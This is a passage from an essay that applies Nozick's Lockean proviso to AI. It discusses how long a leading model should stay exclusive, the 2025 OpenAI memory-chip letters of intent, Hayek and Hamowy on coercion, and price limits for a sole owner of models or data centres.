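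Applied literally, Nozick's rule would have given Anthropic exclusive rights to Claude Fable 5.1's level of ability for 64 days. Epoch AI's average would give a company about four months. US patents, for comparison, generally last twenty years from the date of application.

But the company can keep releasing better models. On December 3 Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, so open models were 93 days behind. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", because closed ones keep making more valuable tasks possible. A company could therefore always have exclusive use of some capability, but not of the same one for long. Whether that matters under the proviso depends on what people need. A farm owner who can manage with a model as good as September's is safe once Kimi comes out, even if Anthropic has something better, but a delay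 of 64 days could be too long if the farm needs the newest model to survive.

A company can keep a closed model exclusive without a patent by keeping its weights secret. A rival that trains an equally good model can already sell it, as Nozick wanted for independent inventors. When a time limit like the one he proposed for patents ran out, the company would not have to hand over its weights, but it could no longer argue that without it people would have had nothing as good. The baseline for judging whether the company left people worse off would then include a model of that ability. If the company also owned the only sites where anyone could run a rival's model, and turned everyone away, people would have a complaint about the sites.

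### Followers who learn from the leader

The lag is a poor measure of how long independent discovery would take, because followers learn from the leader. Nozick wanted to know how long others would have taken "in the absence of knowledge of the invention". AI developers read the methods that other developers publish. They can also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Even a developer who copies nothing learns from a rival's release that a certain level of ability is possible. If Kimi's developers benefited from any of this, they would have needed more than 64 days without it.

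Three other corrections are needed. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the leader's head start may have begun before the release. Public tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public data, but eight to ten months on those with private data. The third correction shortens the lead, because another closed lab may match the leader before any open-weight model does, and that lab counts as an independent discoverer even if it never publishes its weights.

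We can put these corrections together. Let L be the measured lag on tests we trust, h the time the leader had the capability before releasing it, s the time that followers saved by learning from the leader, and c the time by which another closed lab would have beaten the open-weight developers. Then the time to independent discovery, D, is:

> D = L + h + s − c

If L is four months, h is two, s is six and c is three, the exclusive period would be nine months, more than twice the measured lag. Apart from the four months, these numbers are invented, and s is especially hard to estimate because every developer works with knowledge of what the others have done. Like its rivals, the leader trained on public text and used methods that others had published. Because the rivals share so much of this material, they would probably have reached the same result fairly soon even if the leader had released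 nothing.

A court might try to settle the matter by asking followers to prove their independence. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) proposes something similar for copyright. If a court found that a company had infringed copyright in training a model, it would presume that later models trained on that model's outputs were tainted too. Their developers would then have to show independent creation, retrain the models or otherwise establish a clean origin. The proposal is meant to protect the original copyright holders, but a leading AI company might want the same presumption against rivals it suspected of distillation.

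An AI company probably could not claim to own the outputs that others use to distill its model. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that AI companies probably have no intellectual property rights in their models' outputs, and that their rights in the weights are unclear. The companies rely instead on terms of use, whose enforceability the paper also questions. Distillation may therefore be lawful in some cases, but it may still be little evidence of how long independent discovery would have taken.

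### If the leader speeds up

A leader whose AI did much of its research might improve faster than its followers could. On Epoch AI's index, a gap of 8 points and a lag of four months imply progress of about 2 points a month. If the followers continued at that rate while the leader doubled its own to 4, the leader would gain 48 points in a year. The followers, who started 8 points behind, would need to gain 56 to reach the same level. That would take them 28 months, so the lag would have grown from four months to sixteen.

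Recent evidence is mixed on whether open models are catching up with closed ones. Epoch AI's estimate of their average lag rose from three months to four, but Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, which a developer with few users would find hard to match.

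If the lag did grow, Nozick's rule would give the leader a longer exclusive period just as people had fewer alternatives. This follows from his reasoning, since a company that is really sixteen months ahead has given people something they would otherwise have waited sixteen months for. But the company should not benefit from delays it causes. Suppose it also took most of the good data-centre sites, and this cut the followers' progress from 2 points a month to 1. They would then need 56 months instead of 28 to gain 56 points, and the lag would be 44 months instead of sixteen. The maker's defence would not cover the extra 28 months, because they would come from the company's hold on the sites.

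## How a lawful holding becomes limited later

Nozick concluded that a theory with a proviso on acquisition also needs a more complex principle of transfer. If a just sale simply passed on whatever right the seller had, the proviso would be easy to evade. Nobody may claim all the drinkable water in the world, but someone could claim one spring and then buy the others. Under the same simple rule, a company could gain a full right to most of the good data-centre sites by buying them one at a time, each from a willing seller at a fair price.

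### What passes with the title

Nozick's solution was that every title carries a "historical shadow" of the proviso. The first owner gets a right on the condition that the holding does not put other people below their baseline. Nobody can transfer more than they own, so buyers and heirs get the same conditional right. In ordinary times the condition has no effect.

Suppose Tomas claims one of ten springs in a valley, and the other nine stay open. He sells his spring to Rosa, who leaves it to her son Emil, and an earthquake then blocks the other nine. Emil may not turn his neighbours away to die of thirst, even though Tomas's claim harmed nobody and both transfers were honest. The earthquake doesn't make Tomas a wrongdoer, because on Nozick's account his claim breaches the proviso only in combination with everything that happened later. The limit therefore falls on Emil, who owns the spring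 now, and nobody has to undo the earlier sale.

Nozick describes four ways a lawful holding can come under this limit. An owner may openly buy up the rest of the supply. He may also buy it secretly, by making offers to all the separate owners at once, so that each sells believing he can easily buy more from the others. A disaster may destroy everyone else's supply, as when the other water holes dry up. Or several owners, each with only part of the supply, may use their holdings together to shut people out.

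Nozick puts the same limit on Emil, who is blameless, as on a secret bidder, who isn't, because the proviso depends on what other people lose. The bidder can lift the limit by reselling some springs to independent owners who will let people drink, but Emil has to share his water until someone clears another spring. Owners who merely agreed to turn people away can lift it by leaving the agreement.

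The shadow also restricts sellers, because Nozick said that it forbids an owner to transfer his holding into an "agglomeration" that violates the proviso. If a buyer already owns nine springs and plans to shut everyone out, the owner of the tenth has no right to sell it to him. This rule is harder to apply when bids are secret. If ten owners sell on the same morning, none makes the last sale, and each can reasonably believe that the other nine springs are still for sale. But if the whole combination of events violates the proviso, we can limit what the buyer does with the ten springs without deciding which sale to cancel.

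### A limit inside the right

Nozick treated the limit as part of the property right itself, not as an emergency overriding a full right. The neighbours get to drink under either view, but the two views differ on what the neighbours owe Emil.

Suppose Emil's neighbour Petra climbs the fence and drinks. If the emergency overrode Emil's right, she still used something he was entitled to keep from her, so she may owe him payment or an apology. If his right never included the power to keep dying people from the only water, she owes him nothing for drinking without his permission. She might still owe him for a fence she broke needlessly, or for his work if he had pumped the water, because those debts don't depend on whether he had the right to exclude her.

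The same reasoning applies to money an owner has invested. Rosa may have paid a high price for the spring, hoping a drought would one day make it very valuable. On Nozick's view, nobody has to compensate her or Emil when the limit takes effect, because Tomas could not sell her a right to shut out people with no other water. A government that made Emil share would be enforcing the terms of his title. It could matter a great deal to a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres whether a court saw such an order this way or as a seizure of property.

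Nozick conceded that his results might coincide with those of a rule about catastrophes, but he can argue that his exception comes from the reason for allowing appropriation at all. Tomas's claim ended everyone's freedom to use the spring, and it was acceptable only because it left nobody worse off. Without that reason, Nozick would only have moved the exception from outside the right to inside it, which we could do with any rule by rewriting its definition. His argument is convincing for water, but less so for a machine, which nobody was free to use before someone built it.

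### Why cornering a market is hard

Nozick thought the proviso would "(almost?)" never come into effect, because buying up a scarce substance raises the price of what remains, which makes it harder to get all of it. He also believed that a free market would not breach the proviso. People would hardly worry about the possibility, he wrote, if it weren't for the effects of earlier illegitimate action by states. He called this an empirical claim about history and offered no evidence for it.

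In a hypothetical example, ten owners would each sell a spring for 100 today, and each sale raises the price of the next by 20%. A buyer who purchases openly pays 516 for the last spring and about 2,600 for all ten. A buyer who bids secretly to all ten owners on the same day pays 1,000. If control of the whole supply is worth 2,000 to the buyer, the rising price protects people from an open purchase of all ten springs but not from a secret one.

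However, if control is worth 5,000, the open purchase is also profitable. Nozick's argument works only if the last units cost more than the buyer can gain from owning everything, and he gives no reason why they always would. The owner of the tenth spring might hold out for most of the 5,000, but that only affects how the owner and the buyer split the gain. If AI did most of the production in an economy, control of a scarce input to AI could be worth an enormous amount.

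A rising price also hinders everyone else who wants the substance. The buyers with the least money give up first, so a rich buyer's rivals may drop out long before it does. High prices can bring in new supply, but only if someone can produce more, and how much protection this gives depends on how long the new supply takes to arrive.

### The memory letters of October 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI approached two separate owners of a scarce product, memory chips, at about the same time. It announced on October 1 that the South Korean companies Samsung and SK had joined Stargate, its project to build very large data centres (OpenAI, 2025). The two companies planned to scale up production, with a target of 900,000 DRAM wafer starts a month. DRAM is the working memory in most computers, and manufacturers stack it to make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that AI chips need. A wafer is the thin disc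 of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once.

The companies signed letters of intent, which state what the parties hope to do. SK Group (2025) left the volumes to "further discussions", and Samsung (2025) agreed only to "contribute toward" OpenAI's projected demand. Both referred to the same 900,000 wafers, so neither had promised that many by itself. Jie (2026), in *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies*, described the figure as a production target rather than a binding order.

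News reports put the 900,000 wafers at about 40% of world output. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Stargate project to consume up to 40% of global DRAM output* bases that share on analysts' forecast of world capacity in 2025, about 2.25 million DRAM wafers a month. But a South Korean presidential adviser said that OpenAI wanted the wafers in 2029, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s Stargate project taps Samsung, SK Hynix for chip supply* (2025). If capacity kept growing at the 8.7% a year that analysts forecast for 2025, it would reach about 3.14 million wafers a month by 2029, and OpenAI's share would be 29%.

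Prices rose steeply after the announcement. The research firm TrendForce found that contract prices for conventional DRAM rose 45–50% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue* (2026). TrendForce's *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* (2026) forecast a further rise of 90–95% in the next quarter. Together, these rises would nearly triple the price in six months. By the third quarter of 2026, DRAM revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier while shipments had grown only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, so the average price was about four and a half times its level a year earlier. Price growth has since slowed, and EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives a forecast of 0–5% growth a quarter for the second half of 2027.

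It is hard to say how much of this the letters caused. Demand was growing before anyone signed, and CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* reports that world memory sales rose nearly 79% in 2024. It also cites projections that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet would together raise their annual spending on AI data centres from $217 billion in 2024 to about $650 billion in 2026. The letters probably added to the pressure by making other buyers worry more about running short. In December 2025 the third large memory maker, Micron, closed its consumer brand Crucial and moved the production to business and data-centre customers.

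OpenAI also changed its own plans in March 2026, when it and Oracle dropped an expansion of their data centre in Abilene, Texas, from 1.2 to 2 gigawatts, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy*. But OpenAI still wanted memory, and Altman returned to South Korea at the end of October 2026. By then Samsung had sold all the HBM it would make in 2027, and SK Hynix had firm contracts or negotiations covering its output through 2029. TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung* reports that the visit ended without a new supply agreement. Altman would have had less reason to go back if the letters had secured 40% of the world's memory for OpenAI.

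The price of memory did restrain buyers, but unevenly. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that total investment by the big cloud companies will grow 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027, while the share going to memory and storage chips rises from 47% to 68%. If we set their total investment in 2025 at 100, spending on these chips is 93 in 2026 and 202 in 2027, while spending on everything else falls from 105 to 95. More expensive memory would therefore absorb more than all of the growth in their budgets in 2027. Yet the cloud companies were still buying memory, while makers of PCs and phones were reaching the limit of what they could afford, according to TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026).

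### Were these secret bids?

Some commentators have suggested that neither seller knew about the other's deal. A post called "Sam Altman's Dirty DRAM Deal", quoted in hsu.cy (2025), argues that Samsung and SK Hynix would each probably have wanted different terms had they known that the other was about to commit a similar amount. The post calls this "entirely conceivable" but gives no evidence of what either company knew, and the claim remains unconfirmed.

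The public record gives some reason to doubt it. Altman met the chairmen of both groups and South Korea's president together at the presidential office on the day of the announcement. He also said openly that he hoped to get much of the memory from both companies, as Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Surges Over 8%* reports. This doesn't show what each seller knew during the earlier negotiations. But Nozick's secret bidder succeeds because the owners sell before they find out about each other. Samsung and SK Hynix had not fixed volumes or final terms, so even if each was surprised to learn about the other, it could still ask for more.

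The letters resemble Nozick's example in one respect. Before most of the price rise, OpenAI approached two companies that together made about 70% of the world's DRAM. That may have been good timing, but it falls well short of breaching the proviso. OpenAI did not acquire the wafers, and even if it had, it would not have held the total supply. Other buyers could still make deals with the same sellers, as NVIDIA (2026) did in July when it signed letters of intent with SK. There is also no evidence that the shortage pushed anyone below Nozick's low baseline. The most serious complaint in the CSIS account came in June 2026 from American trade associations, whose members included makers of medical devices, but it concerned shortages and costs.

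Suppose OpenAI had instead bought all the memory chips produced by the three large makers, refused to share them, and left people without something they needed to live. It could still have used the same defence as someone who buys up the researcher's drug, because memory chips are manufactured.

### The hiker and the asteroid

Mark Friedman, a libertarian writer, thinks the historical shadow should cover manufactured things too. In an extract from his book *Nozick's Libertarian Project*, posted on his site Natural Rights Libertarian, he discusses two familiar objections to strong property rights. In one, a stranded hiker will die unless she breaks into a deserted cabin. In the other, a misanthropic inventor has a device that can destroy an approaching asteroid but refuses to let humanity use it.

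Nozick's castaway may stay on the island, so it seems that the hiker may enter the cabin. But Friedman, following a suggestion by the philosopher Richard Arneson, points out that without private property the cabin might never have existed, in which case the hiker would have frozen anyway. Perhaps nobody could have developed the asteroid device either. The owners can therefore argue that they leave nobody worse off than in a world without private property.

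Friedman answers by tracing the proviso to Locke's view that everyone has an equal right to preserve themselves, instead of comparing how well people live. The first owners could take land and water only on the condition that they respected this right, which was easy while plenty remained for others. Later owners inherit the advantages of the title, so it is fair that they inherit the condition too. On this reading, the hiker can enter the cabin because its owner is violating her equal right of self-preservation, whatever her life would have been like without private property.

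He limits the exception to clear and immediate danger of death or serious injury that can be avoided only by using the property. Those who benefit must also fully compensate the owner for any use or destruction. This requirement is hard to reconcile with Nozick's claim that the limit is part of the property right itself. If the owner never had a right to keep the hiker out, it is unclear why the hiker should pay to enter. Friedman could answer that she is paying for the firewood she burned and the door she broke. But if she also owes rent for the night, the owner seems to have had a right to exclude her, which the emergency overrode but which still entitles the owner to compensation.

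The asteroid case shows how far Friedman has moved from Nozick. The inventor is much like the drug researcher, whom Nozick allowed to refuse to sell. The metal in the device once belonged to nobody, but humanity needs the device rather than the metal. Friedman must therefore hold that someone who takes material from nature accepts a duty covering whatever they later make from it. Many readers will find that more humane than Nozick's answer about the drug, but it needs further argument, since Nozick denied that a right to life is a right to whatever one needs to live.

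Friedman's reading would weaken an AI company's defence that it made its own model. If a hospital's patients would die within hours without one particular model, the company could not refuse access on the grounds that the model would not exist without it. Someone who had merely lost a job would have no such claim, because Friedman finds in Locke only a right of self-preservation, not a general right to welfare.

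### Who has to know?

Both readings assume that people can tell when the limit applies. In *Lockean Freedom and the Proviso’s Appeal to Scientific Knowledge*, Helga Varden (2010) argues that this assumption conflicts with the freedom Locke's theory is meant to protect. To work out what an owner has taken and what he has left for others, we need to know what counts as a resource and what it is worth. Someone usually has to discover this by their own labour. She thinks Nozick's version needs even more knowledge, because we must also work out whether the goods on the market make up for what people have lost.

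If everyone has a right to this knowledge, the scientist who found it must share the product of her labour, which the theory was supposed to leave under her control. She also loses some freedom to choose her own projects, since she must spend time informing others. If she may instead research whatever she likes, she gains power over other people's property. Varden imagines a geologist who finds oil under some farmers' land and so changes what they may rightfully keep. The geologist might also choose not to survey land belonging to friends. Varden objects that the farmers' rights then depend on one person's choices, when they should depend on a law that binds everybody equally.

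This objection is more serious for theories that promise everyone a fair share of natural resources, since any discovery could change the size of a share. Nozick's baseline is so low that only very large losses count, which avoids most of the recalculation and also weakens Makovi's objection about measurement. Nozick also wrote that the strict limits apply once it is "known" that a holding breaches the proviso, which gives some protection to an owner who could not have realised that it did.

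With AI, however, the owners have much of the relevant knowledge. Outsiders cannot easily see private supply contracts or unreleased models, and the secret bidder relies on that secrecy to succeed. Someone would have to make companies disclose what they hold. Disclosing a contract seems a small burden, because a contract is not a discovery. A company could more reasonably object to revealing research results to show how far behind its rivals were. AI research could also produce cases like the geologist's. If a laboratory found that a little-used mineral made AI far cheaper to run, and people came to depend on the result, the owner of the only deposit could have its rights limited because of research someone else chose to do.

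Varden (2012), in *The Lockean ‘Enough-and-as-Good’ Proviso*, raises a problem for buyers who acted in good faith. Two people, A and B, each have 15 units of land. B makes wine and trades it for eight of A's units, and A drinks the wine. Then a newcomer arrives who is entitled to ten units. A has seven left and needs five to live on, so he can give up only two. B must give up the other eight, even though she earned them through her own work. Varden is criticizing Locke's stricter condition, but Nozick's historical shadow distributes burdens in a similar way. Someone who sells a water hole just before a drought keeps the money, while the buyer has to share the water. Nozick asks less of the buyer than Varden's example does, since she keeps the hole and only has to prevent others from falling below their baseline. Still, a buyer who understood the rule would pay less for any resource that might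 later become the only one left.

In the same paper, Varden objects to letting an owner rely on what markets provide. She argues that a landowner's duty to a newcomer is between those two people, and a generous neighbour's gifts do not discharge it. This seems too strict for water, since an owner who closes his hole leaves no one thirsty if the next one is open. But Varden also points out that no owner can guarantee what others in the market will do. An AI company's right to turn customers away would likewise depend on whether its rivals stayed in business.

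### The same routes in AI

A bankrupt AI company leaves behind chips, model weights and leases on data centres, so its departure only superficially resembles a water hole drying up. The supply survives if its creditors sell these to a new competitor. But if the last remaining company buys them, it has bought up the rest of the supply and can't call its position mere luck. The closer parallel to a drought is a company shutting down its service and deleting the only copies of its model. A state order to close the service could have the same effect.

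Mergers could combine holdings more directly. Suppose two companies own the only data centres able to run a model that people need to live. Either may refuse a customer whom the other will serve. If they merge and refuse that customer, the shadow of the Lockean proviso limits the merged company, even though each company acquired its data centres lawfully and both sets of shareholders agreed to the merger. Rising prices might not prevent such a merger, because the buyer can pay with its own shares and makes one offer for a whole fleet, whereas buying chips order by order would bid up their price. The other company's shareholders would still demand a high price, but they might accept a share in the future monopoly as payment.

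A war could cut off the supply of new chips. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and if fighting stopped its factories, the chips already in data centres would become much more important. Replacing lost production would be slow. CSIS estimates that a new memory plant costs $15–20 billion and typically takes several years to start working. At first, several hyperscalers would still own large fleets, so no single company would own the total supply. One of them could later own it all if the others' data centres were destroyed or if it bought their chips.

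Nozick makes an exception for an owner whose special precautions kept his water hole from drying up. A company that had stockpiled chips before the war might appeal to this exception, but if it bought them during a shortage, it took chips that other people could have had. It would be more like someone who carried water away from the other holes before the drought than someone who lined his own well, which takes no water from the neighbours. Its case would be better if it had paid for a new factory that nobody else would have built.

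Companies could also shut people out without a merger or a disaster. If all the owners of suitable data centres agreed to refuse the same group of people, Nozick's limit would apply to every member of the agreement, even though each still owned only its own property. If one of them then served those people on terms that kept them above their baseline, the others could go back to refusing them.

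## What a sole owner may charge or refuse

If people would die without the only data centres, Nozick's limit forbids the owners to refuse them access, but it is harder to say what the owners may charge. Nozick wrote that someone with the only water hole may not "charge what he will", and that there are "stringent limits" on what he may do with it. He gave no price and no method for finding one. He cited an earlier debate in which defenders of free markets disagreed about whether the owner of a spring in an oasis does anything wrong.

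### Hayek's spring and Hamowy's questions

In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), the economist Friedrich Hayek wrote that coercion occurs when one person's actions are made to serve another's purposes instead of their own. The victim still chooses, but the coercer has arranged the alternatives so that the least painful is the one the coercer wants. Hayek thought sellers could rarely do this. A famous artist who paints portraits only for a very high fee coerces nobody, because people can live without a portrait.

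Hayek made an exception for the owner of a spring in an oasis, in a passage that *Hayek's Conception of Freedom, Coercion, and the Rule of Law* (1980) quotes at length. People settle there expecting to get water at a reasonable price. Then, perhaps because a second spring dries up, they must do whatever the owner demands to survive. Hayek called this "a clear case of coercion". Nozick's last water hole is almost the same case, but Nozick was concerned with what the thirsty lose, while Hayek was concerned with the owner's power over what they do.

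Ronald Hamowy criticized this passage in *Hayek's Concept of Freedom* (Hamowy 1981), first published in 1961 in the *New Individualist Review*. Hayek replied in the same journal, and a 1981 collection reprinted both pieces. Hamowy asked what a reasonable price would be. If Hayek meant the price that competing sellers would charge, nobody could know it, because the owner had no competitors. Hamowy asked whether a dollar a gallon would be coercive, or ten dollars, or a thousand, and what would follow if the owner wanted only the settlers' friendship. He also imagined an owner who thinks the spring is sacred to his gods and will not sell the water at any price. This owner forces nobody to do anything, so Hayek's definition does not seem to cover him. Yet his refusal leaves the settlers to die of thirst, so they would be better off with an owner who charged a cruel price.

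Hayek (1981), in *Freedom and Coercion*, replied that an action is coercive only if it also leaves the victim worse off, in his own view, than he would have been without it. A seller who offers people something new therefore coerces nobody, however high the price. But Hayek kept his exception for the oasis and extended it to similar rescues, such as an urgent operation that only one available doctor can perform. He wanted people in these positions to have a moral and legal duty to help, even if the victim could not pay, and to receive "normal remuneration" if the victim could.

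This partly answers both of Hamowy's questions. The sacred spring's owner would have to provide water, and we may be able to tell what payment is normal from what doctors charge for other operations, or from what water cost while the second spring was flowing. But a spring that never had a competitor has no history of competitive prices, and neither would an AI model that only one company had ever sold.

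Hayek's reason for the exception is also weak. He said that people regard such help as "rights to be counted upon", so refusing it changes their situation for the worse. But Hamowy was disputing whether they have a right to the help, and *Hayek's Conception of Freedom, Coercion, and the Rule of Law* objects that the settlers' assumption about the price was not a contract. The proviso gives a better reason for water, because settlers could have drunk from the spring if nobody had claimed it, whether or not they had counted on doing so. The proviso gives no such reason for the doctor, whose labour was never open to everyone, which is why Nozick let the only surgeon refuse.

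Hamowy was not satisfied with the reply and answered with an example, which the economist Murray Rothbard quotes in Mises Daily's *F.A. Hayek and the Concept of Coercion*. A host insists on formal dress at his party, but a guest who cares greatly about his social standing has his dinner jacket at the cleaner's. The invitation gives the guest one more option, but he would have been happier if the host had never planned a party. So whether the host leaves him worse off depends on whether we compare his situation to one in which he wasn't invited or one in which there was no party.

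An offer of water at a ruinous price leaves the settlers better off than no offer at all, but worse off than if nobody had claimed the spring. Nozick makes the second comparison, so he can object to a price that a thirsty person gladly accepts.

The 1980 article also describes three spring owners who have not colluded but all charge more than the settlers can afford, one of them $500,000 a cup. None is a monopolist, so Hayek would apparently have to say that nobody is coercing the settlers, even though they die. If he replied that the three together hold a monopoly, then any industry would be coercing the people who could not afford its essential products. Nozick can avoid this dilemma because his limit covers separate owners of springs but not an industry that makes its own products.

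### Is refusing to trade ever coercion?

Rothbard thought the owner of the spring may charge whatever people will pay or refuse to sell, so neither Hayek nor his critics should worry about the price. He defined coercion as physical violence, or the threat of it, against someone's person or just property. The owner did not poison the other springs and is not responsible for the desert, and people who are free to make an exchange must also be free not to make it. Rothbard said the same of the only physician in a town during an epidemic. People may condemn him morally if he leaves, but forcing him to treat patients would be enslavement.

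Rothbard then offered a dilemma to anyone who thinks that "economic power" can coerce. Suppose A refuses to trade with B, and B draws a gun and orders A to trade. Rothbard saw only two possibilities: either B is an aggressor and the authorities should stop him, or he is defending himself against A's economic power and they should let him continue or even help him.

His argument about the physician is strong. The 1980 article similarly argues that, by Hayek's own definition, if the state threatens a surgeon until he operates, the surgeon is the one serving another person's purposes. It adds that people would have less reason to invent life-saving operations if success meant losing their freedom to refuse.

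But the argument assumes what it needs to prove about the spring. The thirsty traveller does not need the owner to do anything, because she can walk to the water and drink unless he stops her. If he stops her with a fence and a gun, he is the one using force. Rothbard would call that force defensive, because the water is the owner's just property. But the proviso is meant to settle whether his property right includes the power to keep her out, and we cannot settle that by defining coercion. If Nozick is right, the owner of the only water hole is more like B than A.

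### Locke on buyers in distress

In 1695, the date on the manuscript, Locke wrote a short paper about fair prices called "Venditio", Latin for "a sale". *Euvoluntariness and just market exchange* (Guzmán and Munger, 2013) divides Locke's four examples into those where many people trade and those where one buyer faces one seller.

Locke accepts the market price when many people trade, even in a famine. A merchant from Danzig sends two ships of corn to neighbouring ports. He gets 5 shillings a bushel at Ostend and 20 at Dunkirk, where people are close to starving. Locke does not consider this oppression, provided the merchant charges every buyer at Dunkirk the same. If he sold for less, other traders would buy his corn and resell it at 20. Merchants also take risks to bring food, and would stop bringing it if they often had to sell at a loss.

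Locke's answer is very different when a ship that has lost all its anchors meets another with one to spare. The second captain may weigh the risk of giving up his anchor and decide to keep it. If he sells, however, he may charge no more than he would charge a ship not in distress. Guzmán and Munger take this to mean that the price may only just compensate the seller, so the desperate buyer gets all the gain from the trade. They think this could count as a second Lockean proviso, since the captain still owns the anchor but cannot freely set its price.

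They do not accept the rule for every case. They doubt that the only butcher in Dunkirk who still has meat must sell it at cost, but they also doubt that he may charge as much as a desperate mother will pay. They suggest that the highest just price falls as the buyer becomes more desperate, until it reaches the seller's own valuation. Eric Mack is more critical. In *John Locke on Just Price* (2024), he argues that many of Locke's conclusions are implausible or inconsistent with one another, but he finds a better doctrine in a side remark of Locke's, where a "common law of charity" sometimes takes priority over the "common law of traffic" (trade).

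Locke's example of the anchor is a poor guide to the water hole, because the anchor was never open to everyone and the buyer had no earlier freedom to use it. Locke limits the price by what the sale costs the seller, whereas a limit based on the proviso must depend on what the buyer has lost through the owner's claim to the water hole.

### A price limit from the proviso

Suppose water is worth 1,000 to a traveller, because she will die without it, and drawing it from an open hole takes effort she would pay 10 to avoid. If nobody owned the hole, she would end up with 990. An owner who offers her water he has already drawn may charge at most 10, because a higher price would leave her with less than 990. If she has to draw the water herself, he may not charge her anything.

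More generally, let V be what the water is worth to her and c the effort of drawing it. The proviso requires that V − p be at least V − c, so:

> p ≤ c

V has dropped out, so we can compare the price with the effort of lowering a bucket without deciding what her life is worth. This answers Hamowy's question about reasonable prices without guessing what competing sellers would charge. It also covers demands for things other than money. If the owner demands her friendship, and she would rather put in 10 of effort than pretend to like him, he has asked too much. An owner who refuses to sell leaves her at 0, so the owner of the sacred spring also breaches the proviso unless he lets her drink for free.

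The limit is higher if the hole might have dried up without the owner's work. Let q be the chance that it would have held water anyway. Her baseline is then q times 990, and the owner may charge up to 1,000 minus that amount:

| Chance that the hole would have held water without the owner | Traveller's baseline | Highest price for drawn water |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 990 | 10 |
| 90% | 891 | 109 |
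| 50% | 495 | 505 |
| 0% | 0 | 1,000 |

In the last row, the owner is in the same position as the drug researcher and may charge her everything the water is worth to her. Small disagreements about q now matter a great deal, because the limit rises by 99 for every ten points q falls. The owner also has a reason to exaggerate his part in saving the hole.

This limit can be above or below the competitive price. If the owner's pump raises the water at a cost of 2, competition among several such owners would push the price towards 2, but the proviso lets a sole owner charge 10 and keep 8 as profit. If drawing the water costs him 15, competing sellers with the same costs would have to charge about 15, which is above his limit. But he need not sell at a loss, because he can open the gate and let her draw the water herself.

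Locke's rule for the anchor gives different results again. Suppose the owner wants the water for his camels and would not willingly sell it for less than 300. Locke would let him charge 300 or keep the water, while the proviso would still limit him to 10. Now suppose he has more water than he can use and would sell it for 5. Locke would limit him to 5 even if the hole existed only because of his work. In that case the proviso would allow 1,000.

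So far, the baseline has been a world in which only the water is unowned, as Vallentyne proposes. With a lower baseline, the owner may charge much more. Suppose the traveller also has savings of 500, which she could never have built up in a world without private property. If only the water were unowned, she would have 1,490, so the owner may still charge only 10. If the baseline is a world without any private property, she would have 990, so he may charge 510, which is more than her entire savings.

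That is hard to reconcile with the "stringent limits" Nozick had in mind. It also lets an owner take credit for the whole system of property, most of which he had nothing to do with. If another person owned the only food in the desert, he could make the same calculation and claim the same savings. Each price would be within the limit by itself, but together they would push her far below the baseline. In AI, one company might own all the chip-making machines and another all the data centres, and end customers would pay for both monopolies. Even someone who accepts Nozick's lower baseline for judging private property as a whole therefore has good reason to prefer the narrower one when setting a price.

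### Charging for a model

The same calculation applies to the price of AI, though neither Nozick nor Hayek discussed it. Suppose Hana's farm would fail without an AI model, so access is worth 1,000 a month to her. A company has trained the only suitable model, and nobody else would have made one by now. Her baseline is therefore 0, and the company may charge up to 1,000. The company is in the same position as the owner whose water hole would have been dry without him.

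Suppose the company also owns every site where a large model could run, and that if the sites had stayed open, a rival would be selling an equally good model for 60 a month. Hana's baseline is then 940, and the company may charge no more than 60. If the company's model is better than the rival's would have been, and worth 1,300 to her, it may charge 360, which still leaves her with 940. The company may therefore charge for its improvements over the rival's model, but not for keeping the rival out.

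The case of a company that will not sell access at all is like Hamowy's case of the sacred spring. If the company made the model and does not stop others from making their own, it may refuse, as the drug researcher may. If it owns all the sites, it may not simply turn Hana away, but instead of serving her itself, it could lease a site to a rival who will serve her for 60. That is enough because the proviso protects her standard of living and does not give her a right to a contract with a particular seller.

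Under the proviso, a company that serves everyone except a few people it dislikes cannot justify this by pointing to its other customers' gains, since each person has a separate baseline. Suppose the company that owns all the sites charges Hana only 50 a month, but threatens to cut her off unless she stops criticizing it in public. Her silence counts toward the company's limit of 60, along with the fee. If she would give up more than 10 a month to keep speaking, the company has exceeded that limit. Hayek's worry that a monopolist could demand "unusual performances" fits this demand better than it fits a high bill.

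The proviso is less strict about charging people different prices. If the rival's service would have cost Hana 60 and a farmer in a remote valley 200, the company may charge Hana 60 and the farmer 200. Locke's merchant had to sell "no dearer" to one buyer than to another at the same port, so Locke would probably object if the company charged the farmer more only because he had fewer alternatives. Competition law has its own rules about when a dominant firm must deal with others.

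Terms that forbid customers to build a competing model are more complicated. Suppose a water-hole owner gives travellers a drink only if they promise never to dig a well. Most travellers would not have dug one, so they lose nothing by promising. For someone who would have dug a well and made 300 from it, the promise adds 300 to the price. Nozick might reply that she has lost only an opportunity to appropriate, which the proviso does not cover. But the owner demands this loss in return for water that she would otherwise have had freely, so it seems right to count it as payment. A company limited to charging 60 a month could not charge 50 and also require a promise that costs the customer more than 10 a month, while a company allowed to charge 1,000 could require a very costly promise.

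The promise also affects people who never made it. If every engineer able to build a rival model needs the existing one for their work, and all of them accept the terms, Hana may wait years longer for an alternative. The company should not be able to use the lack of a rival to argue that her baseline is still 0, for the same reason that it cannot benefit from delays it causes by taking the good data-centre sites. We should estimate when a rival would have appeared if the company had not required the promise.

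### Dependence at a fair price

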